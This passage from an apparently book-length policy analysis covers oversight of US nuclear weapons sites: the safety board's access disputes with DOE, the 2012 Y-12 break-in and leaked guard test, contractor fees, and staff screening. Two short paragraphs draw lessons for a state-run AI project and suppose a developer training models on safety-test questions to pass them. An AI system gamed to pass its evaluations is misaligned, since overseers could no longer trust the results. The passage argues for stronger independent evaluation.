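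Congress sided with the Board in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, which narrowed the secretary's grounds for refusing access. The secretary may still refuse someone who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their work, but may not overrule the Board about what its work requires. The act also forbade the Board to publish internal deliberations, which made clear that the Board could see them. GAO later concluded that DOE had been wrong to claim the power to decide on access. DOE replaced the order, and in February 2022 it signed an agreement with the Board on how they would work together.

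That was a victory for the Board, though it took almost four years to get from the order to the agreement. The same act also did the Board some harm. It stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) points out. Members had often stayed until a successor arrived, but now a president could empty the Board by not nominating successors.

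### One member and eight refusals

The Board lost its quorum of three in January 2025, when it fell to two members. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended that October. According to ANS's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, this left only Patricia Lee, a radiation protection specialist whose term runs until October 2027. Summers told ExchangeMonitor, in *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog’s future*, that he understood the administration was vetting two candidates. More than a year later, the U.S. Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)* still listed no nominee for the Board.

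The loss of a quorum matters most for the Board's formal recommendations. After a year without a quorum, the Board "would essentially be able to offer only nonbinding advice", according to a GAO report quoted by The Spokesman-Review. Its recommendations were never binding in the sense that the secretary could always reject them, but the secretary did have to answer them, which is not required for a letter of advice.

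The Board's staff continued their work. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) noted that the Board had sent DOE another report on PF-4 in October 2025. During that autumn's government shutdown, NNSA sent most of its federal employees home for the first time in recent history, while contractors went on working with nuclear material. DNFSB (2026) told Energy Secretary Chris Wright that its staff had kept monitoring the contractors. During those weeks, the Board's staff, who could only advise, did more to oversee the contractors than many of the officials who had the power to enforce safety.

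DOE's cooperation then declined quickly. DNFSB (2025) had no refusals to report to Congress in the first half of 2025. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) reported delays but still no formal refusals. By July, DNFSB (2026) was describing the problems as "the most significant in its history" and listed eight outright refusals in six months, with many more requests that DOE had simply not answered. They included these:

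| What the Board asked for | Reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | The call was only for NNSA and its contractors |
| The Y-12 field office's weekly report | It contained deliberations and matters not yet decided |
| Technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | NNSA had intended them for internal use |
| The schedule of underground plutonium experiments in Nevada | It went beyond the Board's mission |

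Several refusals followed a memorandum of 10 March 2026 from Greg Sosson, of DOE's clean-up office, and James McConnell, who had lamented the missing quality programme at PF-4 nine years earlier. They told field offices that the Board was "an advisory agency" and could not see draft rules. Officials who thought a request might exceed the Board's authority were to provide nothing until headquarters had reviewed it. In April, DNFSB (2026) attached the memorandum to a letter of complaint.

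McConnell and Sosson were right about some of the limits on the Board. Its authority covers only "defense nuclear facilities", which excludes many buildings at a weapons site, and it has no authority over weapon design. Its staff cannot give orders to people running a plant, and it would be dangerous if they tried. But the memorandum quoted the law's exclusion for weapon safety and left out the next sentence, which entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its work. The ban on sharing drafts repeated a position that Congress had rejected six years earlier. The law seems clearly to support the Board on access.

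This has not helped the Board much so far. At Pantex, its staff wanted to check the electrical testers that workers connect to nuclear explosives. A fault could send stray current into the device. NNSA held two meetings with them, then stopped cooperating in March while it considered whether the review was legal, and had given no answer by July. DOE's annual report on criticality safety, due in January, was also missing, despite the past safety failures at Los Alamos. In Nevada, field office lawyers met the Board's staff in April to discuss the refusals, according to *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (DNFSB, 2026). The dispute was still attracting attention in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the missing reports, schedules and databases.

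The Board's ability to publish has also weakened. In July it stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with DOE on a review of sensitive information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. At least one later staff report, the September one describing the near misses at WIPP, still reached the press. But a body that depends on publicity has less influence if the department it criticises can delay publication.

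### DOE rewrites its rules

While DOE was restricting the Board, it was changing the rules that the Board checks. DOE's contractors work under many internal orders, called directives, which become part of their contracts. In 2025 the department began Project Velocity to simplify them. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) reports that a Los Alamos manager told the county council that DOE was reviewing about 80 orders by May 2026. The aim was to speed up work such as making plutonium cores.

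DOE published the first results on 13 August 2026. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both Democrats, counted 46 revised and four cancelled directives, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) put the total at about 58. Murray and Kaptur asked DOE's inspector general to find out who chose the changes and whether contractors wrote any of the text. They said the new rules had ended standardised reporting of incidents and injuries.

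DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) defended the changes as a way to give scientists more time for science while keeping strong protections. DOE correctly noted that Congress, GAO and the National Academies had criticised the complexity of its rules for more than thirty years. Longer rules are not always safer, and one of Los Alamos's many rules on nitrate waste told workers to add the wrong absorbent. But DOE did not publish evidence showing which requirements were safe to remove. If incident reporting has become less consistent, it will also be harder to tell whether accidents are increasing.

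DOE is also changing its radiation rules. It has long required its sites to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. Wright approved removing this principle from all the department's directives and regulations. The Board asked for his memorandum and the draft radiation rule, but had received neither by July 2026. In March, the Board complained that it could no longer follow what DOE was revising (DNFSB, 2026). The department had stopped using the system through which its own safety experts and the Board used to comment on drafts.

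DOE had already rewritten the safety and security orders for a separate programme to build experimental commercial reactors. It shared the new versions with the companies involved but not with the public. NPR obtained copies in January, and DOE published the orders the following month after a records request (NPR, 2026). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longstanding critic of the industry, objected that vague standards had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements (Lyman, *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, 2026). These orders do not govern the weapons laboratories, but a related proposal would delete parts of the worker safety rule that covers contractors at DOE sites generally, according to AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists (*DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations*,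 2026).

### Whether a regulator would do better

The obvious alternative is a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors and can fine their operators or shut plants down. In the mid-1990s, an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of DOE's nuclear sites. The NRC tested the idea at a few of them, but it lapsed after DOE lost interest.

Under licensing, an operator that refuses to show the NRC its testers risks losing permission to use them, whereas work at Pantex continues if DOE ignores the Board. Leaving the NRC's seats empty might also hold up projects the administration wanted, while a president loses little by leaving the Board with one member. The NRC normally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments before changing its rules, which would have made it harder to rewrite the rules in private.

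Defenders of the advisory model can reply that a regulator tends to check for compliance with written requirements, while the Board's engineers can pursue anything that worries them. Because the engineers do not approve the work, they have no past approvals to defend. A licensing body would need hundreds of experts with security clearances, and many weapons buildings are so old that it would have to either waive modern standards or stop the programme. WIPP offers some support for this view, because the drum burst even though New Mexico regulated the site under a legally binding permit and could impose fines.

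A regulator isn't safe from politics either. Trump fired the NRC's former chair, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 (ANS, *White House taps Douglas Weaver for NRC role*). The NRC is now rewriting its rules under an executive order, with 27 rulemakings under way. It has proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. Lawmakers questioned the pace of these changes in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September.

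The advisory model worked tolerably well for about thirty years, mostly because DOE chose to cooperate. The Board got access, its reports embarrassed people, and DOE fixed some of the problems. The weakness was that the Board depended on the goodwill of the department it was supposed to check. A regulator would be slower and more expensive. A determined president could weaken it too, but that would take more effort, and the public would probably hear about it sooner. The best arrangement might be a body that could investigate as freely as the Board and stop a short list of the most dangerous activities until its questions were answered.

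In a state-run AI project, outside evaluators could face the same objections as the Board. Officials might say that a test result was still a draft, or that a model in training was not yet part of the evaluators' remit. The law should let the evaluators decide what they need to see, and bar the project from training or using a more capable model while they wait for it. It should also let evaluators stay on until their successors arrive.

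## The 2012 break-in at Y-12 and the dispute over contractors

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only advise, but NNSA can order a contractor to fix a problem, and can cut its fee or replace it. In 2012 three peace activists broke into Y-12, the Tennessee plant that stores much of the country's bomb-grade uranium. Federal officials there had known for months that the plant's security equipment was breaking down, but they had not intervened because they thought NNSA policy no longer allowed them to.

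### Through three fences

Y-12 keeps its uranium in a fortified building called the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility. In 2012, the plant planned to spend about $150 million on security. Before dawn on 28 July that year, Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed cut through three fences and reached the building's outer wall. One of them was an 82-year-old nun (Liang, *Security Snafu*, 2012). They defaced the wall and beat on it with a hammer, but did not get inside. Prosecutors charged all three (Oak Ridge Today, 2012).

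Gregory Friedman, the inspector general who had investigated the archivist's flash drive at Los Alamos, published his findings a month later in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The alarms had worked, and a guard inside the building responded by looking through a camera that could swivel and zoom. The rules required a fixed camera, partly because an intruder can watch a moving one and dodge it. The swiveling camera showed the activists at the fences, but the guard did not spot them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside.

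Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was a maintenance crew. They told Friedman that crews often arrived after dark without notice. The plant's shift office said that the guard company took part in approving such work, and Friedman could not reconcile the two accounts.

The first guard to drive to the building noticed the activists only when they walked up to his car and surrendered. He stayed in the car to take a call from a supervisor. When he got out, he did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks. The supervisor had to secure the scene. A jury convicted all three activists in 2013, but an appeals court threw out the most serious charge, sabotage, and they left prison in 2015.

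### A daily list of broken equipment

A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. DOE required contractors to start repairing "critical" security equipment within 24 hours. Pantex put its cameras in that category, but Y-12 put its own in a lower one, so repairs could wait. Another device had a feature, which Friedman did not describe, that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. It was broken too, and nobody knew for how long, because staff tested only whether the device was sending a signal.

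The maintenance workers had been busy installing an $85 million security upgrade, and nobody had hired more for the job. NNSA had told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, partly because it expected new technology to make up for having fewer guards. The guard company had reduced its patrols, and the technology was not being repaired.

When a device failed, the plant could send a guard to check each alarm instead. This was meant to be temporary, but one federal official said it could become permanent if a repair cost too much. A senior NNSA security official thought these checks and the frequent false alarms might have made the guards complacent.

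Splitting security between two contractors made the problems worse. B&W Y-12 ran the plant and maintained its fences and cameras, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. WSI raised many concerns about the security upgrade and wanted to delay parts of it. B&W's project manager decided that many of these concerns could wait, and could not tell Friedman how many had been addressed.

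Federal officials and B&W both received a daily list of faulty equipment, but neither worked out how the faults together affected the site's security. The officials blamed NNSA's policy of contractor assurance, under which a contractor checks its own performance and federal staff use the results to decide where to look. They believed they could not press for repairs as long as B&W had recorded the faults and arranged a stopgap. One said he and his colleagues had been told not to report on "how" the contractor worked, only on whether it got the job done.

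Headquarters rated Y-12 highly because it relied on the field office's quarterly reports, which were based on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA pointed out that DOE's inspectors had tested the site in May 2012 and found that it would probably detect an intruder. Friedman answered that the inspectors had tested only the alarm system. The alarms did detect the activists in July, as the inspectors had expected.

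After the break-in, NNSA temporarily suspended nuclear operations, put the guards under B&W's control and gave B&W 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract. Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day. One of the repaired cameras broke down again within days.

### The test in the patrol car

DOE sent inspectors to Y-12 in late August. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, one of them found a copy of a written test in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him. A sample of the guards were due to take the test the next day. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) confirmed that the questions and answers had already reached many of them.

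The inspectors had sent the test to B&W and NNSA to check for accuracy. B&W forwarded it to a manager at WSI, who passed it to two officers. One of them told a daily meeting that he had some revised "job knowledge questions", and emailed them to the shift captains, who sent them further down. His email warned that it would "not be a good idea" for a guard to be holding them during an audit. When WSI ran its own investigation, he gave the company a version of the email without that phrase. He said this was a mistake, but WSI did not believe him and fired him.

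The inspectors rewrote the test before anyone took it. WSI's staff all denied intending to cheat, and Friedman had no direct evidence that they did. But he found the denials hard to believe because the document's heading identified it as a test. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that WSI lost its contract at Y-12.

The inspectors had involved the contractors because federal security staff at many sites did not know enough about guarding to check the questions. At Y-12, the federal official who received the test said commenting on it was not his job. Friedman concluded that weak federal oversight had helped cause the leak. NNSA disagreed and blamed one contractor official for abusing the inspectors' trust. Both can be right, but only Friedman's conclusion explains why a contractor was reviewing its own test.

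Something similar had happened at Y-12 before. In June 2003 the guards fought off four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted they would decisively lose two. The federal site manager found this suspicious and asked for an investigation. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the defenders had watched the simulations the day before. Current and former guards also described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would choose, and guards had put batteries in backwards or smeared mud on the sensors that registered laser hits. The investigators found these witnesses credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees the witnesses named denied the allegations.

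Evidence from other sites shows both cheating and real defeats. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2001), by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), collected many examples. In 1997 Army commandos playing terrorists at Los Alamos carried off enough uranium for a bomb in a garden cart, although dozens of simulations had predicted that the guards would win. At Rocky Flats, a former plutonium plant in Colorado, the guards won some exercises by "shooting" everyone who came out of the building, including the scientists. POGO cited experts who said the defenders lost more than half of all mock attacks, but the real figure is classified. Many of POGO's sources were anonymous insiders who had fallen out with DOE, so its examples are probably not typical, but they do suggest that simulations could be wrong in either direction. The surprising result at Y-12 was therefore weaker evidence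 of cheating than the fact that two guards had seen the attack plans.

### How a contractor earns its fee

The government reimburses a management and operating contractor for the cost of running a site, including its employees' pay. It also pays the contractor a fee, which is essentially its profit. Part of the fee may be fixed, and the rest depends on performance.

Before each year starts, NNSA issues a plan that lists what it will judge. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Plan* for Pantex in fiscal year 2012 split the incentives into an "award fee", which officials set using their judgement, and "performance based" payments, which depended on objective measures. The plan covered the weapons programme, operations and business management, and set goals that several sites had to meet together. After the year ends, NNSA writes an evaluation and sets the fee. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report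 for Babcock and Wilcox Y-12 Technical Services, LLC* for 2011 shows that Y-12's contractor could earn additional money for "stretch" goals. Some contractors can also earn extra years on their contracts, which GAO calls an award term.

B&W Y-12 earned $35.9 million of a possible $60.9 million in fees for the year of the break-in, according to *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million* (Huotari, 2013). NNSA withheld all the money that depended on security and deducted another $10 million. If these two penalties make up the whole $12.2 million that the breach cost the company, the security portion was worth only about $2.2 million, or less than 4 per cent of the available fee. A manager choosing between repairing cameras and finishing other work therefore had little financial reason to repair the cameras. The $10 million deduction was a stronger incentive, but only if the company expected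 a serious breach and expected NNSA to punish it.

### Three contractors at Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos for more than sixty years without having to compete for the contract. Profit was not its motive, since the most it could earn in 2004 was $8.7 million. After the Lee case, the missing hard drives and a scandal over employees' purchases, DOE announced in 2003 that it would invite bids. Los Alamos National Security, a consortium of the university, Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and a company that later became part of URS, won the contract and took over in June 2006. DOE hoped that industrial firms would run the laboratory's operations better than academics had. By 2014 the consortium could earn $63.4 million a year.

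NNSA was lenient at first. In 2012 it extended the Los Alamos and Livermore contracts by a year although neither laboratory had met all its targets, as ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 4* reported. NNSA then made the targets harder, and in 2013 both laboratories missed out on an extension for the first time.

NNSA stopped being lenient after the accident with the Los Alamos waste drum in February 2014. Its *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) gave the consortium a separate rating for each of five objectives. Federal contracting rules limit how much of an award fee a contractor can earn at each rating.

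| Objective | Rating | Share of award fee allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very Good | 76–90% |
| Other national security work | Very Good | 76–90% |
| Science, and other DOE work including waste | Satisfactory | Up to 50% |
| Operations | Unsatisfactory | None |
| Leadership | Satisfactory | Up to 50% |

If the objectives had counted equally, these ratings could have earned the consortium up to 56 per cent of its award fee. NNSA instead declared a "first-degree performance failure" and paid $6.25 million in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). That total was less than the fixed part of the fee, which Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* put at $17 million.

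The table also shows how a laboratory's successes can obscure an accident. NNSA credited Los Alamos with completing all 127 of its main weapons milestones, but the laboratory had renegotiated one of them because its plutonium building was largely shut.

Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015) reported that NNSA also refused to extend the contract and took back a year it had already granted, so the contract would end on 1 October 2017. James Conca, a nuclear waste specialist, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington was punishing many people for one person's terrible mistake. The managers who approved the faulty packing procedure were also to blame, but Conca was right that most of the laboratory's staff had nothing to do with it.

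The consortium again failed to earn an extension in 2015, and NNSA invited new bids. In June 2018 NNSA chose Triad National Security, made up of the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation. Triad took over that November. The competition took so long that the old consortium stayed for roughly the year that NNSA had taken away. The University of California, which DOE had once wanted to expose to competition, was part of all three arrangements.

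### Whether the money made a difference

The best evidence that financial incentives work comes from Livermore, which had a similar contract to Los Alamos and most of the same owners, and also missed its extension in 2013. The following year, NNSA praised Livermore's managers for turning things around (Jacobson, 2015, *PERs Highlight Very Different Years for Los Alamos, Livermore in FY 2014*). But Los Alamos had its worst year after the same penalty, although its staff had packed the drum before they could have learned much from losing the extension. Since the owners and contracts were so similar, the difference between the two laboratories probably had more to do with their managers and the work they were doing.

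B&W's security problems at Y-12 continued after it lost $12.2 million. NNSA cut the company's fee over security again in 2014 and later proposed a $240,000 fine for mishandling classified information, according to NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation at Y-12 National Security Complex* (2016). When NNSA proposed the fine, another company was already running the plant.

That company, Consolidated Nuclear Security, won the contract for Y-12 and Pantex together in January 2013. Because of the break-in, NNSA had added the guards to the contract partway through the competition and given bidders 30 days to revise their proposals, as Oak Ridge Today's *Security breach given due consideration in Y-12, Pantex award* (2013) reported. The change was sensible because it made one company responsible for both the cameras and the people watching them. But Bechtel, which led the new contractor, had also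 been a partner in the old one. Few companies can run a nuclear weapons plant, so competition often gives the same firms a different share of the work.

Competitions are also slow and sometimes fail. NNSA awarded the next contract for Y-12 and Pantex in 2021, then cancelled the award in 2022 after losing bidders protested. GAO urged NNSA in a report to keep better records of what it learned from each competition, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements*. At Los Alamos, the new contractor has had its own safety problems, including repeated fires in the plutonium building's glove boxes.

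Award fees can also make oversight worse. In 1997 David Ridenour, the federal head of security at Rocky Flats, resigned and wrote to the energy secretary that his supervisor had told him to help the contractor win its award fee. This is one unhappy employee's account, but the incentive he described is plausible, because a poor evaluation reflects badly on the federal field office as well as the contractor. Contractors also have a reason to report fewer problems if they lose money for reporting them.

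Large penalties seem to get executives' attention, and they show the public that someone has been punished for a failure, but there is much less evidence that they prevent rare disasters. The $57 million that the Los Alamos consortium lost was a small fraction of what its drum cost the government.

### Too little oversight or too much

After the break-in, Friedman warned NNSA to think carefully before reducing federal oversight any further. Two years later, the panel led by Norman Augustine and Richard Mies seemed to conclude the opposite. It thought the government had stopped treating the laboratories as trusted partners and was checking individual transactions instead, which cost a lot and found little. It wanted fewer such checks, and fixed fees instead of award fees.

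A congressional commission on all 17 of DOE's national laboratories, led by Jared Cohon and T. J. Glauthier, agreed in 2015. It counted more than fifty earlier reviews of the laboratories over four decades, many of which had made the same complaints. It thought the government should decide what work it wanted and let the laboratories decide how to do it, and that the laboratories should be open about their performance in return. The commission also recommended fixed fees, with other rewards and penalties for managers.

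The officials at Y-12 thought they were doing something close to this. They had left the "how" to the contractor, which had not repaired broken cameras. The commission could fairly answer that Y-12 lacked the accurate reporting that the arrangement also requires, since the contractors' reports to headquarters were misleadingly positive. But detecting misleading reports requires federal staff who understand the work and sometimes inspect it in person.

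GAO has kept DOE's contract management on its High-Risk List, which covers federal programmes especially vulnerable to waste and mismanagement, since 1990, originally because DOE's oversight of contractors was inadequate. GAO removed DOE's Office of Science from the listing in 2009, and in 2013 it narrowed the rest to contracts and to projects costing at least $750 million, according to GAO's *DOE's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*. The Office of Science also uses contractors to run its laboratories, so the contractor model does not always produce bad management. However, those laboratories mostly do open research, which is easier for outsiders to judge than the work of a weapons plant.

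NNSA still has trouble controlling its projects. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns on its major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and combined delays from 9 years to 30. In 2022, NNSA's administrator set up a team to find ways to speed up the agency's work. GAO criticized the agency in 2025 for not monitoring whether the resulting reforms were making its old problems worse.

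The most detailed recent evidence on contractor assurance comes from DOE's clean-up office, which is separate from NNSA but follows the same DOE order. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) looked at three sites. Two of the field offices had declared their contractor's system effective without defining "effective". At one of these sites, Hanford, the contractor sampled 33 serious problems and found that it had improperly closed 13 of them. At Idaho, workers were at risk of excessive radiation exposure in 15 incidents over eight months before the contractor noticed the pattern, and headquarters did not know about it. At Los Alamos, an internal review found that managers had pressed staff to classify problems as minor.

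GAO found no evidence that any of the three contractors had lost money for assessing its own performance poorly. It also cited a 2024 study by DOE inspectors, who examined about 4,000 problems at nine sites and judged that contractors had mismanaged a quarter of them. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety rules as optional improvements.

DOE has been slow to settle what contractor assurance is for. In 2015 GAO asked NNSA to clarify how officials should use it, and DOE's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* (2025) still listed that recommendation as open as of September 2024. DOE and GAO also disagree about whether some other recommendations have been completed. In an October 2025 list of recommendations that GAO considered open, DOE marked two about judging contractors' costs as having been closed years earlier.

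The reviews can be reconciled. Y-12 had plenty of paperwork, including a daily list of faults, quarterly reports and annual ratings, but very few federal staff who would go to a broken camera and demand that someone repair it. The Augustine–Mies panel was probably right that much routine checking was useless, and Friedman was right that officials should have intervened. Cutting the paperwork would help only if the government used the savings to hire people who could inspect the work. GAO's evidence suggests that this has not happened. Clean-up officials said in 2026 that they expected to rely more on contractors' self-assessments because they were short of staff.

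### Britain takes its laboratory back

Britain has tried direct ownership. Its Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs and builds the country's nuclear warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire. The government ran the sites itself until 1993, when it brought in a contractor on the American model. In November 2020, when the contractor was a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Jacobs and Serco, the Ministry of Defence announced that it would end the contract several years early. It took ownership of AWE in mid-2021.

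Ministers said the change would simplify the ministry's relationship with AWE and give it more flexibility in managing the nuclear deterrent. They did not accuse the consortium of a particular failure, though AWE had struggled with large projects. In January 2020 the National Audit Office, Britain's counterpart to GAO, reported that a new warhead assembly building at Burghfield was more than six years late and more than £1 billion over its original budget. The contract left the government to pay most of the extra cost, so it is reasonable to ask what the government gets for a contractor's fee.

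Nationalisation changed less than the word suggests. AWE remained a company with its own board and kept its workforce. It also stayed under Britain's independent nuclear regulator, which, unlike the advisory board that oversees American weapons sites, licenses the sites and can prosecute their operator. The government no longer pays a consortium to manage AWE, and ministers can change its priorities without negotiating with shareholders. It is hard to tell whether AWE now does better work, because it has been expanding to build a new warhead and would have had higher costs and new problems under any owner. The Burghfield building was still unfinished when the ministry took over.

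American experience gives some reason to doubt that government employees would be better at security than contractors. The guards who escort nuclear weapons on American roads work directly for the government. According to POGO, they lost six of seven simulated attacks in 1998. They won a live exercise the next year, but an attacker noticed that a guard was carrying an outline of the attack plan.

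A state-run AI project would probably hire a company to run it, and could learn more from Y-12 than from the argument over ownership. The government would need its own specialists to attack the project's network without warning, and they should have the power to order repairs. The government should also keep security and alignment tests away from the people they assess. A company whose fee depended on its models passing a safety test would have a strong reason to train them on the questions. A fixed fee would weaken that temptation, as long as the government was willing to replace managers who hid bad results.

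## Screening and monitoring laboratory staff

The people who did the most damage to the secrecy of the American weapons programme, such as Fuchs and Koval, were insiders with passes, so DOE puts a lot of effort into deciding whom to trust and watching them afterwards. The government investigates people before clearing them, and DOE makes further checks on those who handle bombs or plutonium. Staff have to work in sight of each other around the most dangerous items, and software records what people do on some of the computer networks.

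### Background checks and a false answer at Oak Ridge

An applicant for a clearance fills in the SF-86, a long form that asks about jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview people who know the applicant. They used to repeat the investigation every few years, but the government has been replacing these repeat investigations with continuous automated checks for arrests, unpaid debts and similar warning signs.

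Much of the screening depends on what the applicant chooses to reveal. *Former Oak Ridge National Laboratory Employee Sentenced To Federal Prison* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, describes a recent attempt to get around it. Portia Anyamba, a former brigadier general in the South African Air Force, worked in the national security office of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2023 and 2024. (The laboratory does mostly open science and is separate from neighbouring Y-12.) She was in regular contact with an officer of South Africa's civilian intelligence agency who was then its deputy chief at the embassy in Washington.

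Anyamba was also applying for a clearance. The form asked whether she had continuing contact with any foreign national, and whether she had dealt with representatives of a foreign government in the past seven years. She answered no to both. When investigators began interviewing her references, she warned the references that they were sensitive about foreign connections and added, "please don't mention anything about the embassy".

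In February 2024, FBI agents watched her meet the officer at a Knoxville restaurant and go on to a hotel. Before another meeting that November, he reminded her to bring "the laptop". Just before she reached him, agents stopped her and took it. She pleaded guilty to acting as a foreign agent and to lying on the form. On 17 June 2026, a judge sentenced her to six months in prison, two years of supervised release and a $9,500 fine.

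In their announcement, the prosecutors do not accuse Anyamba of passing on classified information, and the light sentence suggests that they could not show much harm. The case is still a fair test of the background check, because Anyamba told the same kind of lie as Koval, whom the Army had hardly checked. The FBI already knew who Anyamba's contact was, and that may have done more to expose her than anything on the form or in the interviews. A spy whose contact the FBI did not know would have had a better chance of going undetected.

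### The Human Reliability Program

DOE requires more than a security clearance for people who could steal or set off a bomb. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* applies to anyone who works on nuclear explosives or has access to large, weapon-usable quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium. It also covers people who guard or transport these explosives and materials, and people who know the weaknesses in how DOE protects them on the road.

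Members of the programme need a Q clearance. Every year a supervisor reviews their behaviour, a doctor examines them, and managers and DOE's personnel security staff decide whether they can stay. They take unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. They must not have used a hallucinogen in the past five years, or have had a flashback from one they took earlier. Those who work on nuclear explosives may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift.

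Supervisors look for warning signs such as deceit, repeated money problems, hostility and unusual stress. Members must report the same signs in each other and in themselves, and must immediately disclose any physical or mental condition of their own that needs treatment. DOE resolves any doubt about a person against that person.

This kind of monitoring is a sensible way to find someone who is drinking too much or struggling mentally. It is less useful against a disciplined spy like Fuchs, whose colleagues admired how carefully he followed the rules. It may also discourage people from seeing a doctor, since an employee who asks for help with depression could lose the job, at least temporarily. Baker and Hamilton thought fear of punishment similarly discouraged reporting at Los Alamos after the hard drives went missing.

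Another limitation is that the programme mostly covers people with access to physical objects such as plutonium. A programmer like Lee, who worked with design codes, would not have fallen under the main categories. DOE can add other posts whose holders could seriously harm national security, but managers must first check whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the addition unnecessary. This is a good rule, because such controls can work even when DOE has misjudged someone's character.

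The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, would make many of the department's regulations, including those for the Human Reliability Program, lapse unless officials renewed them. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless it drew significant objections. DOE could renew a regulation as often as it liked, for up to five years at a time. That might force officials to reconsider old requirements, but a missed deadline could also end the programme's legal basis.

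### Watching people and networks

GAO explains that the authorised people in charge of nuclear explosives and other sensitive items must be able to see each other or the items without obstruction. A thief or saboteur then has to recruit a colleague, deceive one or wait for one to look away. If one employee in a thousand were a spy and supervisors paired people at random, both members of a pair would be spies only about once in a million pairings.

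Under a two-person rule, a spy may recruit a colleague rather than wait to be paired with another spy by chance. Greenglass gave the Soviets a list of colleagues who might be willing to help. The rule also requires each partner to understand what the other is doing. The archivist who took documents home from Los Alamos in 2006 had colleagues nearby, but they were used to seeing the scanning staff at the computer racks. Still, the rule has a great advantage over screening because nobody has to work out who the spy is.

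The equivalent for computers is user activity monitoring, software that can record what a person does on a device so that analysts can look for anything unusual. Lee's copying left records too, but nobody looked at them. Monitoring also requires analysts who know enough about each person's work to tell a theft from a backup.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating as they answer yes-or-no questions. The examiner looks for stronger reactions to the important questions than to comparison questions. DOE had long used the test to investigate particular incidents. It began screening staff with polygraphs in March 1999, after the Lee scandal broke, although examiners had just disagreed about whether Lee had passed.

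In 2000, DOE asked the National Academies to review the science of polygraph testing, which led to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In the report's best-known calculation, the Council assumed that 10 of 10,000 employees were spies and that the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The Council did not expect a real polygraph to be this accurate.

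The examiner has to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing. With a sensitive threshold, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies but also fails 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal staff, or about 16 per cent. With a strict threshold, it fails only 39 loyal staff, or about 0.4 per cent, but catches just 2 spies.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
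| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

Under the sensitive threshold, investigators would have 1,606 suspects and no quick way of finding the 8 spies among them. Doctors can often follow a crude screening test with a better one, but the Council pointed out that no better test exists for lying. Under the strict threshold, passing the test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

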